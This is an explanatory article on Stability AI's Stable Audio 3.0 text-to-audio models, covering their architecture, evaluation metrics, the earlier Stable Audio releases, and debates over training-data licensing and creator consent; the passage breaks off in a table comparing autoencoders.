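# Stable Audio 3.0: Stability AI's Open-Weight Music and Sound Models

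## The four models and the ideas needed to understand them

Stable Audio 3.0 is a family of four generative AI models that turn a written description into instrumental music or sound effects. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, released it on 20 May 2026. A user types a prompt, chooses a length in seconds and gets a stereo recording. The two larger models can make tracks up to 6 minutes 20 seconds long. Anyone can download three of the four models, but the largest is available only through Stability AI's online service and its agreements with businesses.

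None of the four models generates songs with lyrics. Some coverage blurred this, including eWeek's *Stability AI Releases Stable Audio 3.0 for Longer AI Songs* (2026), and the company's own announcement mentions "full song composition". But the technical report, *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026), describes a family of models for instrumental music and sound effects and puts lyrics outside its scope. Its comparisons with systems that can generate singing used only instrumental prompts.

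The sizes and lengths below come from that report. The purposes mostly follow Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Audio 3.0, the model family built with open-weight models*.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Maximum length | Purpose | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small SFX | 459 million | 2 minutes | Sound effects on phones and consumer laptops | Yes |
| Small | 459 million | 2 minutes | Music on the user's own device, without a connection | Yes |
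| Medium | 1.4 billion | 6 min 20 s | Longer and more coherent music, plus sound effects | Yes |
| Large | 2.7 billion | 6 min 20 s | Music platforms and creative apps with heavy traffic | No |

A parameter is a number adjusted during training, and a model's weights are all its parameters together. More parameters usually make a model more capable and always require more memory and arithmetic. The two Small models share a design, but Evans and colleagues trained one for music and the other for sound effects because they found that sound-effects data made the music less coherent at this size. The README of the code repository, Stability AI's *Stable Audio 3* (2026), lists them at 433 million parameters, about 6 per cent below the report's figure, with no explanation for the difference.

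A model has open weights when the public can download them. The term does not refer to the licence or the training data. Medium's weights are open, but an organisation with more than $1 million in annual revenue needs a paid licence to use them commercially. Businesses can arrange to run Large on their own machines, but its weights are not open because the public cannot download them.

### From a prompt to a waveform

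The example used here is a sample request from the download page for Medium (*stable-audio-3-medium*). The request is for three minutes of house music at 124 BPM (beats per minute), with the mood of a sunny festival among friends.

Medium has to produce a waveform, a long list of numbers that set the position of a loudspeaker's cone at each instant. The sample rate is the number of these values per second. Stable Audio 3.0 uses a rate of 44,100, the same as a compact disc, and works in stereo, with one list for the left channel and another for the right. Three minutes of audio therefore takes 15,876,000 numbers. A single beat of the house track takes more than 21,000 in each channel.

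Composing in that form is awkward, so the models generate a compressed version first and expand it afterwards, an approach called latent diffusion. They rely on an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns audio into a much shorter numerical form, the latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into audio. The autoencoder in Stable Audio 3.0 is called SAME, and a later section describes its design. SAME replaces every 4,096 samples of stereo sound with one vector (an ordered list) of 256 numbers. This reduces the house track to 1,938 vectors, roughly five per beat, with 32 times fewer numbers in total.

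Stability AI used the encoder in training to compress the recordings from which the generator learned, and users need it to edit existing audio. Generating from text alone doesn't use the encoder, because there is no recording to compress. The generator produces the latent instead.

The diffusion transformer is a type of transformer, a neural network that processes the elements of a sequence together. Its central operation is attention, which computes how relevant the other positions in the sequence are to each position and mixes in information from them accordingly. This is useful for music because repetition is important. A bass line two minutes into a house track can match the one at thirty seconds because each position can draw on the other directly.

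The transformer receives the prompt as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a word or a clip of audio, with similar things getting similar numbers. T5Gemma, a text model from Google, converts the prompt into a sequence of 256 embeddings, adding padding if the prompt is short. Attention lets each position in the music use information from those embeddings, so "124 BPM" can influence every bar. The transformer also receives the requested length as an embedding.

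The transformer begins with random numbers, or noise, in the same shape as the latent it must produce. It learned what to do with noise from real recordings that the training procedure had spoiled by a known amount. If $x_0$ is the latent of a real recording, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $t$ is a number from 0 to 1, the spoiled version is

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon .$$

At $t = 0$, $x_t$ is the clean latent, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. The transformer receives $x_t$, $t$, the prompt and the length, and is trained to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the clean latent to the noise. Generation goes in the opposite direction, from noise to music. Subtracting $t$ times the predicted direction from $x_t$ gives an estimate of the clean latent.

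The software removes the noise over several sampling steps, although one subtraction would be enough in principle. A single estimate from pure noise is poor because countless house tracks fit the prompt, and a network trained in this way tends towards their average, which sounds like none of them. Each step removes some of the noise, which makes the next estimate easier. Early steps have to settle the broad layout of the track, and later ones can fill in detail. The standard version of Medium takes eight steps, whereas Evans and colleagues ran the base model with fifty.

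After the last step, the decoder expands the 1,938 vectors into a waveform. The decoder limits the quality of the output because, however good the composition in the latent, the listener hears only what the decoder can reconstruct.

### The alternative: one token after another

The main rival approach is autoregressive, meaning the model produces a track in order and bases each new piece on those before it. The pieces are tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary that a decoder can turn into sound. A chatbot writes text in much the same way.

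*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) calculates how many steps MusicGen, an open autoregressive model from 2023, needs to generate a clip. MusicGen divides each second into 50 frames and describes each frame with four tokens, each drawn from a table of 2,048. It staggers the four token streams so that it can predict one token from each at every step. A 30-second clip therefore takes about 1,500 steps. At that rate, the three-minute house track would take about 9,000 steps, while Medium takes eight.

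This comparison overstates diffusion's advantage, though, because one of Medium's steps processes the whole track, while one of MusicGen's adds a fiftieth of a second. Waiting time therefore can't be judged from step counts. Which method is faster depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the output. It is also unsettled which method produces better quality. Modrzejewski and colleagues know of only one comparison that used the same data and architecture for both, and it found neither better overall.

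Autoregressive models also handle different lengths more easily, because they can stop generating at any point. A diffusion model has to fix the size of its block of noise before it starts. Older audio diffusion models always used the maximum size and filled the unused part with silence. Stable Audio 3.0 avoids this waste by matching the block to the requested length.

### What the published sizes leave out

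The parameter counts in the table cover only the diffusion transformer. Medium also needs SAME-L, the large version of the autoencoder, which has 852 million parameters. The two total about 2.25 billion parameters, which is why the download page lists the "1.4 billion" model at 2B. The 1.4 billion figure also excludes T5Gemma.

Small and Small SFX use SAME-S, which has 108 million parameters and brings each model's total to roughly 567 million. Medium is about three times the size of Small by the published figures, and about four times when SAME's parameters are included. Including them narrows the gap between Medium and Large from nearly double to about 1.6 times, because both use SAME-L.

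Parker, Evans and colleagues (2026) released the weights of both autoencoders with *SAME*. The part of Large that turns latents into sound is therefore public, and only its generator is closed.

### Three ways to score the output

Claims about the quality of these models rest on two automatic measures and one human one.

The Fréchet Audio Distance, or FAD, compares a set of generated recordings with a set of real ones. A fixed audio network converts every clip to an embedding, so that each set becomes a cloud of points. FAD summarises each cloud by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, which records how far and in which directions the points spread, and then measures how far apart the two summaries are:

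$$\mathrm{FAD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $g$ marks the generated set, $r$ marks the real set, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. The formula doesn't use the prompts, so a model could ignore them and still score well if its output as a whole resembled the real set. FAD also can't grade the house track by itself, because it needs a collection. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that with a small collection, the score is noisy and tends to be too high.

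FAD also depends on which network supplies the embeddings. *MuQ-Eval* (2026) cites a rank correlation of only 0.14 between listeners' preferences for generated music and FAD computed with VGGish, a common choice (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). On music that researchers had deliberately altered, *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.49 for the same version of FAD, against 0.84 for a newer measure called MAD. Evans and colleagues used a different network, LAION-CLAP, because they found that it matched human perception best, though they publish no figures to show this. The low correlations therefore do not directly apply to their results. In their own tests, however, listeners rated the sound effects of a rival model, Woosh Flow, about the same as those of Small SFX (3.45 and 3.35 out of 5 for quality), while Woosh Flow's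 FAD was much worse (0.580 against 0.395). Evans and colleagues attribute the worse score to Woosh Flow's restricted range of frequencies.

The CLAP score asks whether the audio fits the prompt. CLAP is a type of model trained on pairs of recordings and descriptions to give each recording an embedding close to that of its own description. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings $a$ (audio) and $b$ (text),

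$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which rises towards 1 as they point in the same direction. It measures fit, and a badly produced track can fit its prompt perfectly well.

CLAP measures even the fit between prompt and audio only roughly. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) swapped one property between two instruments in the captions of 400 real recordings, so that "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became a clean guitar and a distorted piano. They then tested whether four models of this type scored the true caption above the false one. Average accuracy ran from 43 to 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. In another test, on 300 pairs of mixes that differed only in which instrument entered first, LAION-CLAP was right 50.8 per cent of the time. Cheng and Lerch used a different trained version of LAION-CLAP from the one used for Stable Audio 3.0's scores, but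 the other three models failed in much the same way. If a user asks for the bass to enter before the drums, the CLAP score probably won't reflect whether it did.

Another reason for caution is that Evans and colleagues computed FAD and the CLAP score with the same LAION-CLAP model, so both scores can fail to reflect the same flaws in the audio. They also used a separate CLAP model, which reads latents directly, to steer the last stage of training. A good CLAP score therefore partly reflects how well the models learned what the training rewarded.

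The human measure is the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings of each clip from 1 to 5 on a stated quality. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) describes this rating format as common in the field. Evans and colleagues asked about overall quality, relevance to the prompt and, for music, musicality, meaning coherent melody and harmony. Listening tests remain the main check on generated music, according to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026), because automatic measures do not capture musicality or emotional effect. Their usual weakness is small size. Stability AI's researchers ran this test on their own models with 14 participants, too few to rank models whose averages differ by a tenth of a point.

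## The earlier Stable Audio models, 2023 to 2025

Stability AI released five audio models before Stable Audio 3.0, in two lines. Versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 were commercial products with private weights. Stable Audio Open and Stable Audio Open Small had open weights and were trained on different recordings from the commercial models.

| Model | Released | Maximum length | Training audio for the generator | Access |
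|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio (1.0) | September 2023 | 95 seconds | AudioSparx | Website |
| Stable Audio 2.0 | April 2024 | 3 minutes | AudioSparx | Website and API |
| Stable Audio Open | June 2024 | 47 seconds | Freesound, Free Music Archive | Open weights |
| Stable Audio Open Small | May 2025 | 11 seconds | Freesound | Open weights |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | September 2025 | 190 seconds | AudioSparx | Website, API, partner platforms, enterprise licence |

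AudioSparx is a commercial stock-music library. Freesound and the Free Music Archive are sites where people share recordings, many under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on stated conditions. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the provider's servers.

### The first Stable Audio and its timing numbers

Stability AI had dabbled in music before it launched a commercial music product. Complete Music Update's *Stability AI launches music-generating AI tool* (2023) mentions an open-source project called Harmonai and an animation competition built around Peter Gabriel's music. The first commercial product, a website called Stable Audio, opened on 13 September 2023. Subscribers could download 90-second tracks for commercial projects. The limit for free users is unclear, as the press release from Stability AI (2023) gives 20 seconds and Stability AI's *Announcing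 Stable Audio, a product for music & sound generation* gives 45.

The underlying model could generate 95 seconds of audio, which was long for the time. *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (Evans, Carr and colleagues, 2024), which describes the model, reports that most earlier diffusion models for music generated 30 seconds or less. The researchers trained their model on 806,284 AudioSparx files, about 19,500 hours in total.

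The technical contribution of Evans and colleagues was timing conditioning. Audio diffusion models usually learned from fixed-length chunks cut at random from longer recordings. A model trained only on these chunks tends to produce similar ones, so its music could begin or stop in the middle of a phrase. Evans and colleagues labeled every chunk with its start time in the original file and the file's total length, both in seconds. A 95-second chunk that starts 14 seconds into a three-minute track is labeled 14 and 180. The generator receives both numbers as embeddings, alongside the prompt. It can then learn how openings sound from chunks that start at 0, and how endings sound from chunks that run to the end of the file.

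The same numbers set the length of a new track. For a 30-second track, the user set the start to 0 and the total to 30. The model then filled the first 30 seconds of its 95-second output with music and the rest with silence, which the software trimmed off. This method was reliable, but generating a short clip took 8 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), as long as generating a full-length one.

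### The resignation of Ed Newton-Rex

Ed Newton-Rex, who led the audio team, resigned two months after the launch over a 23-page submission to the US Copyright Office in which Stability AI argued that AI development is a fair use of existing content. Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission or payment. Willison (2023) quoted Newton-Rex's statement on 15 November.

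In *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, Newton-Rex wrote that he did not see how training generative models could qualify as fair use. Courts consider a use's effect on the market for the original work, and these models can produce material that competes with the works they were trained on. He also thought it wrong, regardless of the law, for companies worth billions to train on people's work without consent when the resulting models might replace those people. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, replied that fair use "supports creative development", according to the BBC's *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*.

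Newton-Rex was proud of Stable Audio, which used licensed recordings and shared revenue with the rights-holders, and his resignation was not an accusation against it. He told the BBC that his criticism applied to every AI company that took the fair-use position, and he admitted that licensing and revenue sharing would not work for everybody. Stability AI in effect had different policies for music and images. It had licensed its music, while the picture agency Getty was suing it for allegedly scraping 12 million images to train Stable Diffusion.

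### Version 2.0 and the longer track

Stability AI released Stable Audio 2.0 on 3 April 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The new version raised the advertised maximum track length to three minutes and let users upload a recording to be transformed according to a prompt. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Audio 2.0* explains that the training audio again came from AudioSparx, whose artists could opt out.

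The main change in *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024) was to replace the first model's U-Net generator with a diffusion transformer of 1.1 billion parameters. A U-Net shrinks its input through several levels and then expands it again, and the first model's version worked mostly on neighbouring values, with some attention added. The paper also introduced an autoencoder that describes each second of audio with 21.5 vectors instead of the first model's 43. Halving the number of vectors greatly reduces the transformer's attention work, which grows with the square of the sequence length.

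The researchers aimed for tracks of 4 minutes 45 seconds, a length that would cover most popular music, according to metadata for some 600,000 popular tracks, and still fit in a GPU's memory. They trained the model for 70,000 GPU-hours on audio of up to 3 minutes 10 seconds, then for another 15,000 on audio of up to 4:45. The automatic scores did not get worse at the greater length. The finished model made a 4:45 track in 13 seconds, while MusicGen needed nearly 13 minutes. However, Stability AI advertised the product as making three-minute tracks.

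Some rival systems first generated a coarse plan of the piece, in the form of "semantic tokens", and then filled in the sound. Evans and colleagues argued that a model could learn musical structure without such a plan if it trained on long enough stretches of music. In their listening test, 26 music producers and researchers rated the structure of the 4:45 tracks as good, but the structure of two-minute tracks from the same model as only fair. The paper suggests that this is because two-minute files in the training data may often be repetitive loops. The test is limited evidence because the team picked two "outstanding generations" for each condition, so the ratings reflect the model's best output and are a poor guide to what a subscriber would get on a first try.

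### Stable Audio Open

Stability AI released Stable Audio Open on 5 June 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Stability AI debuts open version of its Stable Audio music generator tool*, 2024). It was the first model in the family that people could download, and it could generate up to 47 seconds of audio. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) explains why an open model was needed and lists the company's own versions 1.0 and 2.0 among the models without public weights.

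Stable Audio Open was a variant of Stable Audio 2.0 with a different text encoder, T5, which was already public. The main change was the training data. Instead of recordings from AudioSparx, the team used 486,492 Creative Commons recordings, 472,618 from Freesound and 13,874 from the Free Music Archive.

That choice affected what the model could do. By the paper's totals, the average Freesound recording lasts 48 seconds, and common tags include "single-note", "drum" and "field-recording". Finished pieces of music came mainly from the much smaller Free Music Archive portion. The evaluation used a Fréchet distance that works like FAD but uses OpenL3 embeddings, and lower scores are better. On instrumental music, Open scored 96.5 and version 2.0 scored 71.3 at its three-minute setting. Open did better on everyday sounds, scoring 78.2, while every commercial version in the test scored more than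 100.

Stable Audio Open also had trouble with prompts that combined several sounds. Given a prompt for a man speaking while a crowd laughed and applauded, it produced the man speaking and mild background noise, but no laughter or applause. According to Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Audio Open*, the open model was for samples and sound effects, and the commercial one was for full tracks of up to three minutes.

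*Audio Generation Clear of Copyrights*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, described the open-weight model at release as available for noncommercial use. Stability AI's download page, *Stable Audio Open 1.0*, now lists the Community License, which permits commercial use by smaller organisations. Users still have to log in and share their contact details to download the files.

### New management

Both 2024 releases came out while Stability AI was between permanent chief executives. Mostaque had stepped down in March, when the company was short of money, and two interim chief executives replaced him. In June, a group of investors rescued the company with new funds. Prem Akkaraju, the former head of the visual-effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive. Sean Parker, a co-founder of the file-sharing service Napster and the first president of Facebook, became executive chairman.

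Stability AI's move from images into audio began before Akkaraju took over. The company already had its audio team and first two commercial audio models, and it kept releasing image and video models under him. The clearer change was in whom the company sold to. Mostaque's Stable Audio was a website for musicians and enthusiasts. Under Akkaraju, who describes the company as "creative people making tools for creatives", Stability AI sought partnerships with large media businesses and took investment from some of them, including two major record companies.

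### Open Small and version 2.5

The next model, Stable Audio Open Small, was released in May 2025 and designed to run on phones without an internet connection. It came out of a partnership with Arm, which designs the processors in nearly all smartphones. The two companies had already got Stable Audio Open to run offline on a phone, and Arm reported a 30-fold speed-up that cut the wait from minutes to seconds.

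In *Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training* (2025), Novack, Evans and colleagues cut the generator from 1.06 billion parameters to 0.34 billion by using fewer and narrower layers. They also trained it further with a new adversarial method, which Stable Audio 3.0 later adopted, so that it needed far fewer sampling steps. The resulting model made almost 12 seconds of stereo audio in about 7 seconds on a phone, or in 75 milliseconds on an H100 data-centre GPU, which was 100 times faster than Stable Audio Open.

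The tradeoff was a limit of eleven seconds per clip, which is enough for a drum loop or a door slam. According to Stability AI's download page, *stable-audio-open-small*, Novack and colleagues dropped the Free Music Archive tracks from the generator's training data because they were aiming at sound effects and loops, although the autoencoder had been trained on both sources.

Four months later, Stability AI brought the speed-up to its commercial line with Stable Audio 2.5. RightsTech's *Stability AI’s enterprise audio model cuts production time from weeks to minutes* (2025) relayed the company's claim that the model was the first audio generator built for enterprises. Stability AI said it could generate three-minute tracks in under two seconds on a GPU, using the method first used in Open Small. The model also introduced inpainting, which the company described as uploading audio, choosing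 a starting point and having the model generate the rest. Brands could pay Stability AI to fine-tune a model on their own sound library, and the advertising group WPP offered 2.5 to its clients.

The maximum length, though, was 190 seconds, about the same as version 2.0 had offered 17 months earlier. The model also worked badly at lengths shorter than it had trained on, one of the faults Stable Audio 3.0 was meant to fix.

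### What to compare six minutes with

Until May 2026, no Stable Audio model with open weights could generate a long track. Press reports on Stable Audio 3.0 often compare its maximum of 6 minutes 20 seconds with either 47 seconds or three minutes, without explaining that the first was the limit of an earlier open-weight model and the second that of a closed one.

The maximum audio length rose eightfold for downloadable models, from 47 seconds to 380, and doubled for the commercial service, from 190 seconds. The company's 2024 research model had already reached 285 seconds, three quarters of the new maximum.

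Version 2.0 doubled the maximum length by halving the number of latent vectors per second of audio. The first Stable Audio produced one vector for every 1,024 samples in each channel, so its 95 seconds came to 4,096 vectors. The same number lasted 190 seconds in version 2.0 and lasts 380 seconds in Stable Audio 3.0, which halved the rate again. The sequence of vectors that the generator has to keep coherent is therefore no longer than it was in 2023, but each vector covers four times as much music, which makes the autoencoder's task harder.

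The open models could generate only short clips because their developers trained them on short sequences. Stable Audio Open compressed sound at the same rate as version 2.0, but its training sequences had only 1,024 vectors, a quarter of the length used in the first stage of training the commercial model. Open Small's limit of 11.89 seconds corresponds to 256 vectors. Medium is the company's first audio model to combine open weights with the full commercial length. Evans and colleagues trained it on both AudioSparx, which the commercial models had used, and the same Freesound recordings they had used for Stable Audio Open.

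## What the models were trained on

Stability AI trained Stable Audio 3.0 on 1,278,902 recordings, according to its download page for Medium. The page lists two sources, both of which the company also used for the earlier models.

| Source and terms | Recordings | Share of total | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSparx, private agreement | 806,284 | 63.0% | Not public |
| Freesound, CC0 | 266,324 | 20.8% | None |
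| Freesound, CC BY | 194,840 | 15.2% | Credit the author |
| Freesound, Sampling+ | 11,454 | 0.9% | Credit the author; limits on copying and advertising |

AudioSparx accounts for about three quarters of the playing time, because its files average 87 seconds, nearly twice as long as the Freesound recordings. According to Evans and colleagues' 2024 paper on the first Stable Audio, 66 per cent of the AudioSparx files are music, 25 per cent are sound effects and 9 per cent are stems (recordings of single instruments from a larger piece). Music files are much longer than the others, so music makes up 94 per cent of AudioSparx's playing time.

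The type of audio in the training data varies with length. In their report on Stable Audio 3.0, Evans and colleagues describe most of the short examples as loops and most of the long ones as ambient or classical music. The models therefore had few six-minute house tracks to learn from.

A research group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona runs Freesound, which held 714,671 sounds at the end of 2025. Stability AI's selection, which dates from 2024, is about two thirds that size. Freesound's *2025 in numbers* lists sound effects as by far the largest category and notes that people who upload music tend to share isolated parts instead of full compositions.

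### What the Freesound licences allow

A person who publishes a sound under CC0 gives up copyright in it, so anyone can use it for any purpose without credit. CC BY also allows any use, including commercial use, but users must give appropriate credit, link to the licence and indicate any changes, according to Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026). They can do this in any reasonable way that doesn't suggest the author endorses them.

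Sampling+, an older licence, lets people sell work that transforms a sound but share the unaltered sound only for noncommercial purposes. It also bans use in advertising, except to promote the work itself or its author. Creative Commons' *Celebrating Freesound 2.0, retiring Sampling+ licenses* (2011) explains why the organisation retired it. The licence requires uses to be "partial" and "highly transformative", which makes little sense for a two-second door slam, and it was unclear what counted as promotion. Freesound originally required Sampling+ for every upload, which its founder, Bram de Jong, later called the wrong choice.

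About 11,000 sounds on Freesound still carry the Sampling+ licence, so the 11,454 that Stability AI used must be nearly all of them. They make up under 1 per cent of the training set but are the hardest part to reconcile with a general-purpose commercial model. Sampling+ forbids using the original sounds in advertisements, but someone could use Medium to make one. Whether the ban covers that advertisement depends on whether the law treats a model or its output as an adaptation of the training sounds, which is unsettled.

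Freesound also offers CC BY-NC, which rules out commercial use. Stability AI's list contains no recordings under that licence.

### How the researchers screened Freesound

A Creative Commons label is only as good as the uploader's right to apply it. Somebody can upload a clip of a hit record and mark it CC0, and the label then gives no valid permission. Evans and colleagues describe a filter for such cases:

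1. They ran the Freesound recordings through PANNs, a neural network that tags sounds and gives each tag a score.
2. They flagged any recording in which music-related tags scored at least 0.15 for 30 seconds or more.
3. They sent the flagged recordings to a "trusted content detection company", which they don't name, to check for copyrighted material.
4. They removed whatever the company identified.

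"Copyrighted" here must mean material that the uploader had no right to share, since CC BY recordings are also under copyright. The 0.15 threshold is low, so the tagger would have flagged recordings with only a faint sign of music. But the 30-second rule leaves a real gap on a site full of short clips, because a ten-second sample taken from a record would never reach the detection company. The filter would also miss a line of film dialogue. It is evidence of care, but Evans and colleagues don't report how many recordings they removed or how often the check missed something, so it doesn't prove that the remaining 472,618 recordings are free of unauthorized material.

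### Is "fully licensed" accurate?

Stability AI announced that all the models are trained on "fully licensed data". Evans and colleagues write "licensed and Creative Commons data", which suggests that they treat the two as separate categories. Creative Commons recordings make up 37 per cent of the total.

MusicRadar reported that Stability AI obtained AudioSparx's music for the first Stable Audio through a data access agreement. Consent from the musicians themselves is weaker. Stable Audio's *Training data* states that all AudioSparx artists could opt out of versions 1.0 and 2.0, so Stability AI treated artists who never answered as willing. Evans and colleagues give no figures for opt-outs or payments in 3.0. The number of AudioSparx files has not changed since 2023, so if artists had a later chance to withdraw, either none did or the researchers repeated an old count.

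The argument for calling the Freesound recordings licensed is that their uploaders chose public licences that let anyone use the sounds commercially without asking and make no exception for AI. Freesound itself broadly took this view in a blog post in June 2024, just after Stable Audio Open came out. It found no copyright restriction on training with CC0 sounds, and recommended that developers use CC BY and Sampling+ sounds only if they credit the authors in a public list. It did not address the advertising ban in Sampling+.

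Creative Commons (2025) says that copyright law often permits AI training regardless of the licence, so licence conditions have limited application. If so, Stability AI hardly needed the licences, and the same reasoning could cover ordinary commercial records. This is close to the fair-use argument that Newton-Rex resigned over. If copyright law does not permit the training, Stability AI needs the licences and has to meet their conditions for the 206,294 recordings that require credit.

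The company publishes a list of the recordings, and Evans and colleagues link to it. When Stable Audio Open came out, however, people had to sign up to see the list. Frederic Font, who coordinates Freesound, said in a forum thread that the list should be fully public and that Freesound had asked the company to fix this. A moderator, Sadiquecat (2024), had opened the thread, *Freesound in the era of generative Artificial Intelligence*.

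Another user in the thread argued that a list of inputs was not enough, because CC BY requires credit for each use and therefore for each sound the model generates. Font replied that this would apply only if an output counted as an adaptation of particular training sounds, which it normally doesn't. The exception is memorisation, where a model reproduces part of a recording it was trained on. According to Creative Commons' guide to AI training, the only way to detect memorisation at present is to find outputs substantially similar to the original. A user who generated a copy of a training recording would owe its creator credit but have no practical way of knowing it.

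The objection that uploaders never agreed to AI training is mainly moral. Many chose their licences years before anyone could generate sound from text. Tim Prebble, commenting on Freesound's blog post, called a Creative Commons release "an act of generosity" that AI companies were now exploiting, with no way to opt out. Pier Bover, a user for almost 20 years, deleted everything he had uploaded. Creative Commons partly agrees with the objection. Its *Update on CC Signals* observes that people often interpret a CC licence as permission to train. In separate licensing guidance, Creative Commons adds that not every AI use of openly licensed work is appropriate, and it considers the licences sometimes the wrong tool for deciding such questions.

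Not all uploaders object, though. One of the site's most prolific recordists, klankbeeld, was sceptical at first but within weeks was supplying city recordings to a French university for AI training. Freesound saw the share of CC0 uploads fall in 2024 and suspected that worry about AI was the reason, but the share rose to a record 72 per cent in 2025. That figure reflects the choices of people who still upload, so it is weak evidence of the views of those who left, or of those who uploaded in 2008 and have not thought about it since.

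Freesound had considered an opt-out in 2024 but decided to follow the Creative Commons licences, which don't offer one. Early in 2026 it tested a setting that let uploaders state a preference about AI training, but not refuse it altogether. Font explained in the same thread on the Freesound Forums that his team did not want to encourage the view that no AI is good, but would add the option if the community wanted it. Users did, and Freesound's *New “Generative AI preferences” panel* now includes "No generative AI". Font has said that the legal force of these preferences is unclear.

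The panel came too late to affect Stable Audio 3.0, because Stability AI had selected the Freesound recordings two years earlier. The panel's options do show that agreement to training might not extend to every model. One option allows training only for models that are open source and freely available to the public. Large was trained on the same Freesound recordings as Medium but has closed weights, so it would not qualify.

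"Fully licensed" is therefore defensible in a narrow sense, because each recording, apart from anything the filter missed, came with either a contract or public terms that allow at least some commercial use. But the technical report's wording is better, because most people who read "fully licensed" in an announcement about responsible AI will assume that the creators agreed to the training, and there is no evidence that the Freesound creators did.

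Partly because of the phrase, some press reports also wrongly implied that Stability AI trained the models on recordings from its partners Universal and Warner. Evans and colleagues list no record-company catalogue among their sources, and the announcement mentions the two companies only as partners.

### Old recordings, new models

The AudioSparx total exactly matches that of the 2023 model, and the Freesound recordings are the ones used to train Stable Audio Open. Stability AI therefore had all of this audio by the middle of 2024, but first trained one generator on both collections in 2026.

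New data therefore probably contributed little to the better music in Stable Audio 3.0. Freesound has few finished pieces of music, and Stability AI had the AudioSparx music from the start. The more likely causes are the new autoencoder, the redesigned generator and the further training after flow matching. Parker and colleagues provide direct evidence for the autoencoder's effect. They trained autoencoders of several designs on AudioSparx audio, then trained a generator of about Medium's size on the latents from each, and the quality of the generated music differed considerably.

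This conclusion is tentative because nobody has published a version of Medium trained on AudioSparx alone, which would show what Freesound added. The text paired with the recordings may also have changed, even if the audio did not, and better descriptions can improve how a model responds to prompts.

The Freesound data probably did help with sound effects. AudioSparx has about 200,000 effects files, and Freesound adds more than twice as many recordings, most of them not music. Stable Audio Open's better scores on everyday sounds also suggest that it helped. Only the generator benefits, though. Parker and colleagues trained SAME only on the AudioSparx collection, so even Small SFX turns latents into sound with a decoder that wasn't trained on Freesound.

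### How metadata became prompts

A text-to-audio model needs a description for every training recording. Evans and colleagues assembled the 1.3 million prompts from the information that came with the files. An AudioSparx track has a title, a description, keywords, and fields such as tempo, genre, mood and instruments. A Freesound recording has a title, tags and a description.

For each training example, the software picked a random selection of these fields and joined them with commas. Several further choices were made by the equivalent of a coin toss:

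- For AudioSparx, the software either kept the field names, as in "Moods: Uplifting", or left them out.
- For Freesound, it used either a caption rewritten by a large language model or a prompt built from the title, shuffled tags and description.
- For both, it shuffled or thinned out the fields half the time, and put the whole prompt in lower case half the time.

For a house track in the library with a tempo of 124 BPM and an uplifting mood, the training text might be "Genre: House, BPM: 124, Moods: Uplifting" one time and just "uplifting, house" another. This variety matters because users write prompts in many styles, from full sentences to a couple of keywords, and a model trained on one fixed format would work poorly with the others. Users can also ask for "124 BPM" because tempo was one of the fields.

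The library's format affects how the finished models respond to prompts. Evans and colleagues found that prompts work significantly better when they begin with "TrackType: Music, VocalType: Instrumental," for music or "TrackType: SFX," for sound effects, and they recommend that all users add these labels. Because AudioSparx has a field for vocal type, it presumably contains some vocal tracks, and the "Instrumental" label steers the model away from them.

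Metadata of this kind mostly describes a recording as a whole, by its genre, mood and instruments. No field records that the bass enters before the drums. A free-text description might mention it, but the models will have been trained on far more information about what a track contains than about the order in which things happen.

### Why there are two Small models

Training on sound effects made Small's music worse, which Evans and colleagues attribute to the model's limited number of parameters. A small network has less capacity to learn both music, where a drum pattern has to stay in time for two minutes, and sounds such as street recordings, which have no such structure.

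Small and Small SFX began as one model, trained on the mixture of AudioSparx and Freesound. For the final part of flow-matching training and all later stages, Small used only AudioSparx, and Small SFX used only a higher-quality subset of Freesound. Evans and colleagues say that this improved the sound of both, but they publish no scores for a Small trained on the mixture throughout, so the size of the gain is unknown. They also don't say whether they removed AudioSparx's own sound effects from Small's later training. If they kept them, the problem with training Small on the mixture was mainly Freesound's recordings, not sound effects in general.

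The split also makes consent a bigger question for Small SFX than for Small. Small SFX finished its training entirely on recordings from Freesound's uploaders, while Small finished on AudioSparx alone. Small had started on the mixture, though, so all four models were trained on some Freesound recordings.

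## How sound is compressed before generation

Parker and colleagues give SAME's compression ratio as 4,096, but that figure applies only to time. At 44,100 samples a second, it gives about 10.77 latent vectors a second. Each vector's 256 numbers stand for 4,096 samples in each of two channels, so the count of numbers falls much less:

$$\frac{2 \times 4096}{256} = 32 .$$

The same sum for the earlier autoencoders shows what changed.

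| Autoencoder | Samples per vector | Vectors per second | Numbers per vector | Numbers per second | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Stable Audio | 1,024 | 43.1 | 64 | 2,756 | 32 times |
| Stable Audio Open | 2,048 | 21.5 | 64 | 1,378 | 64 times |
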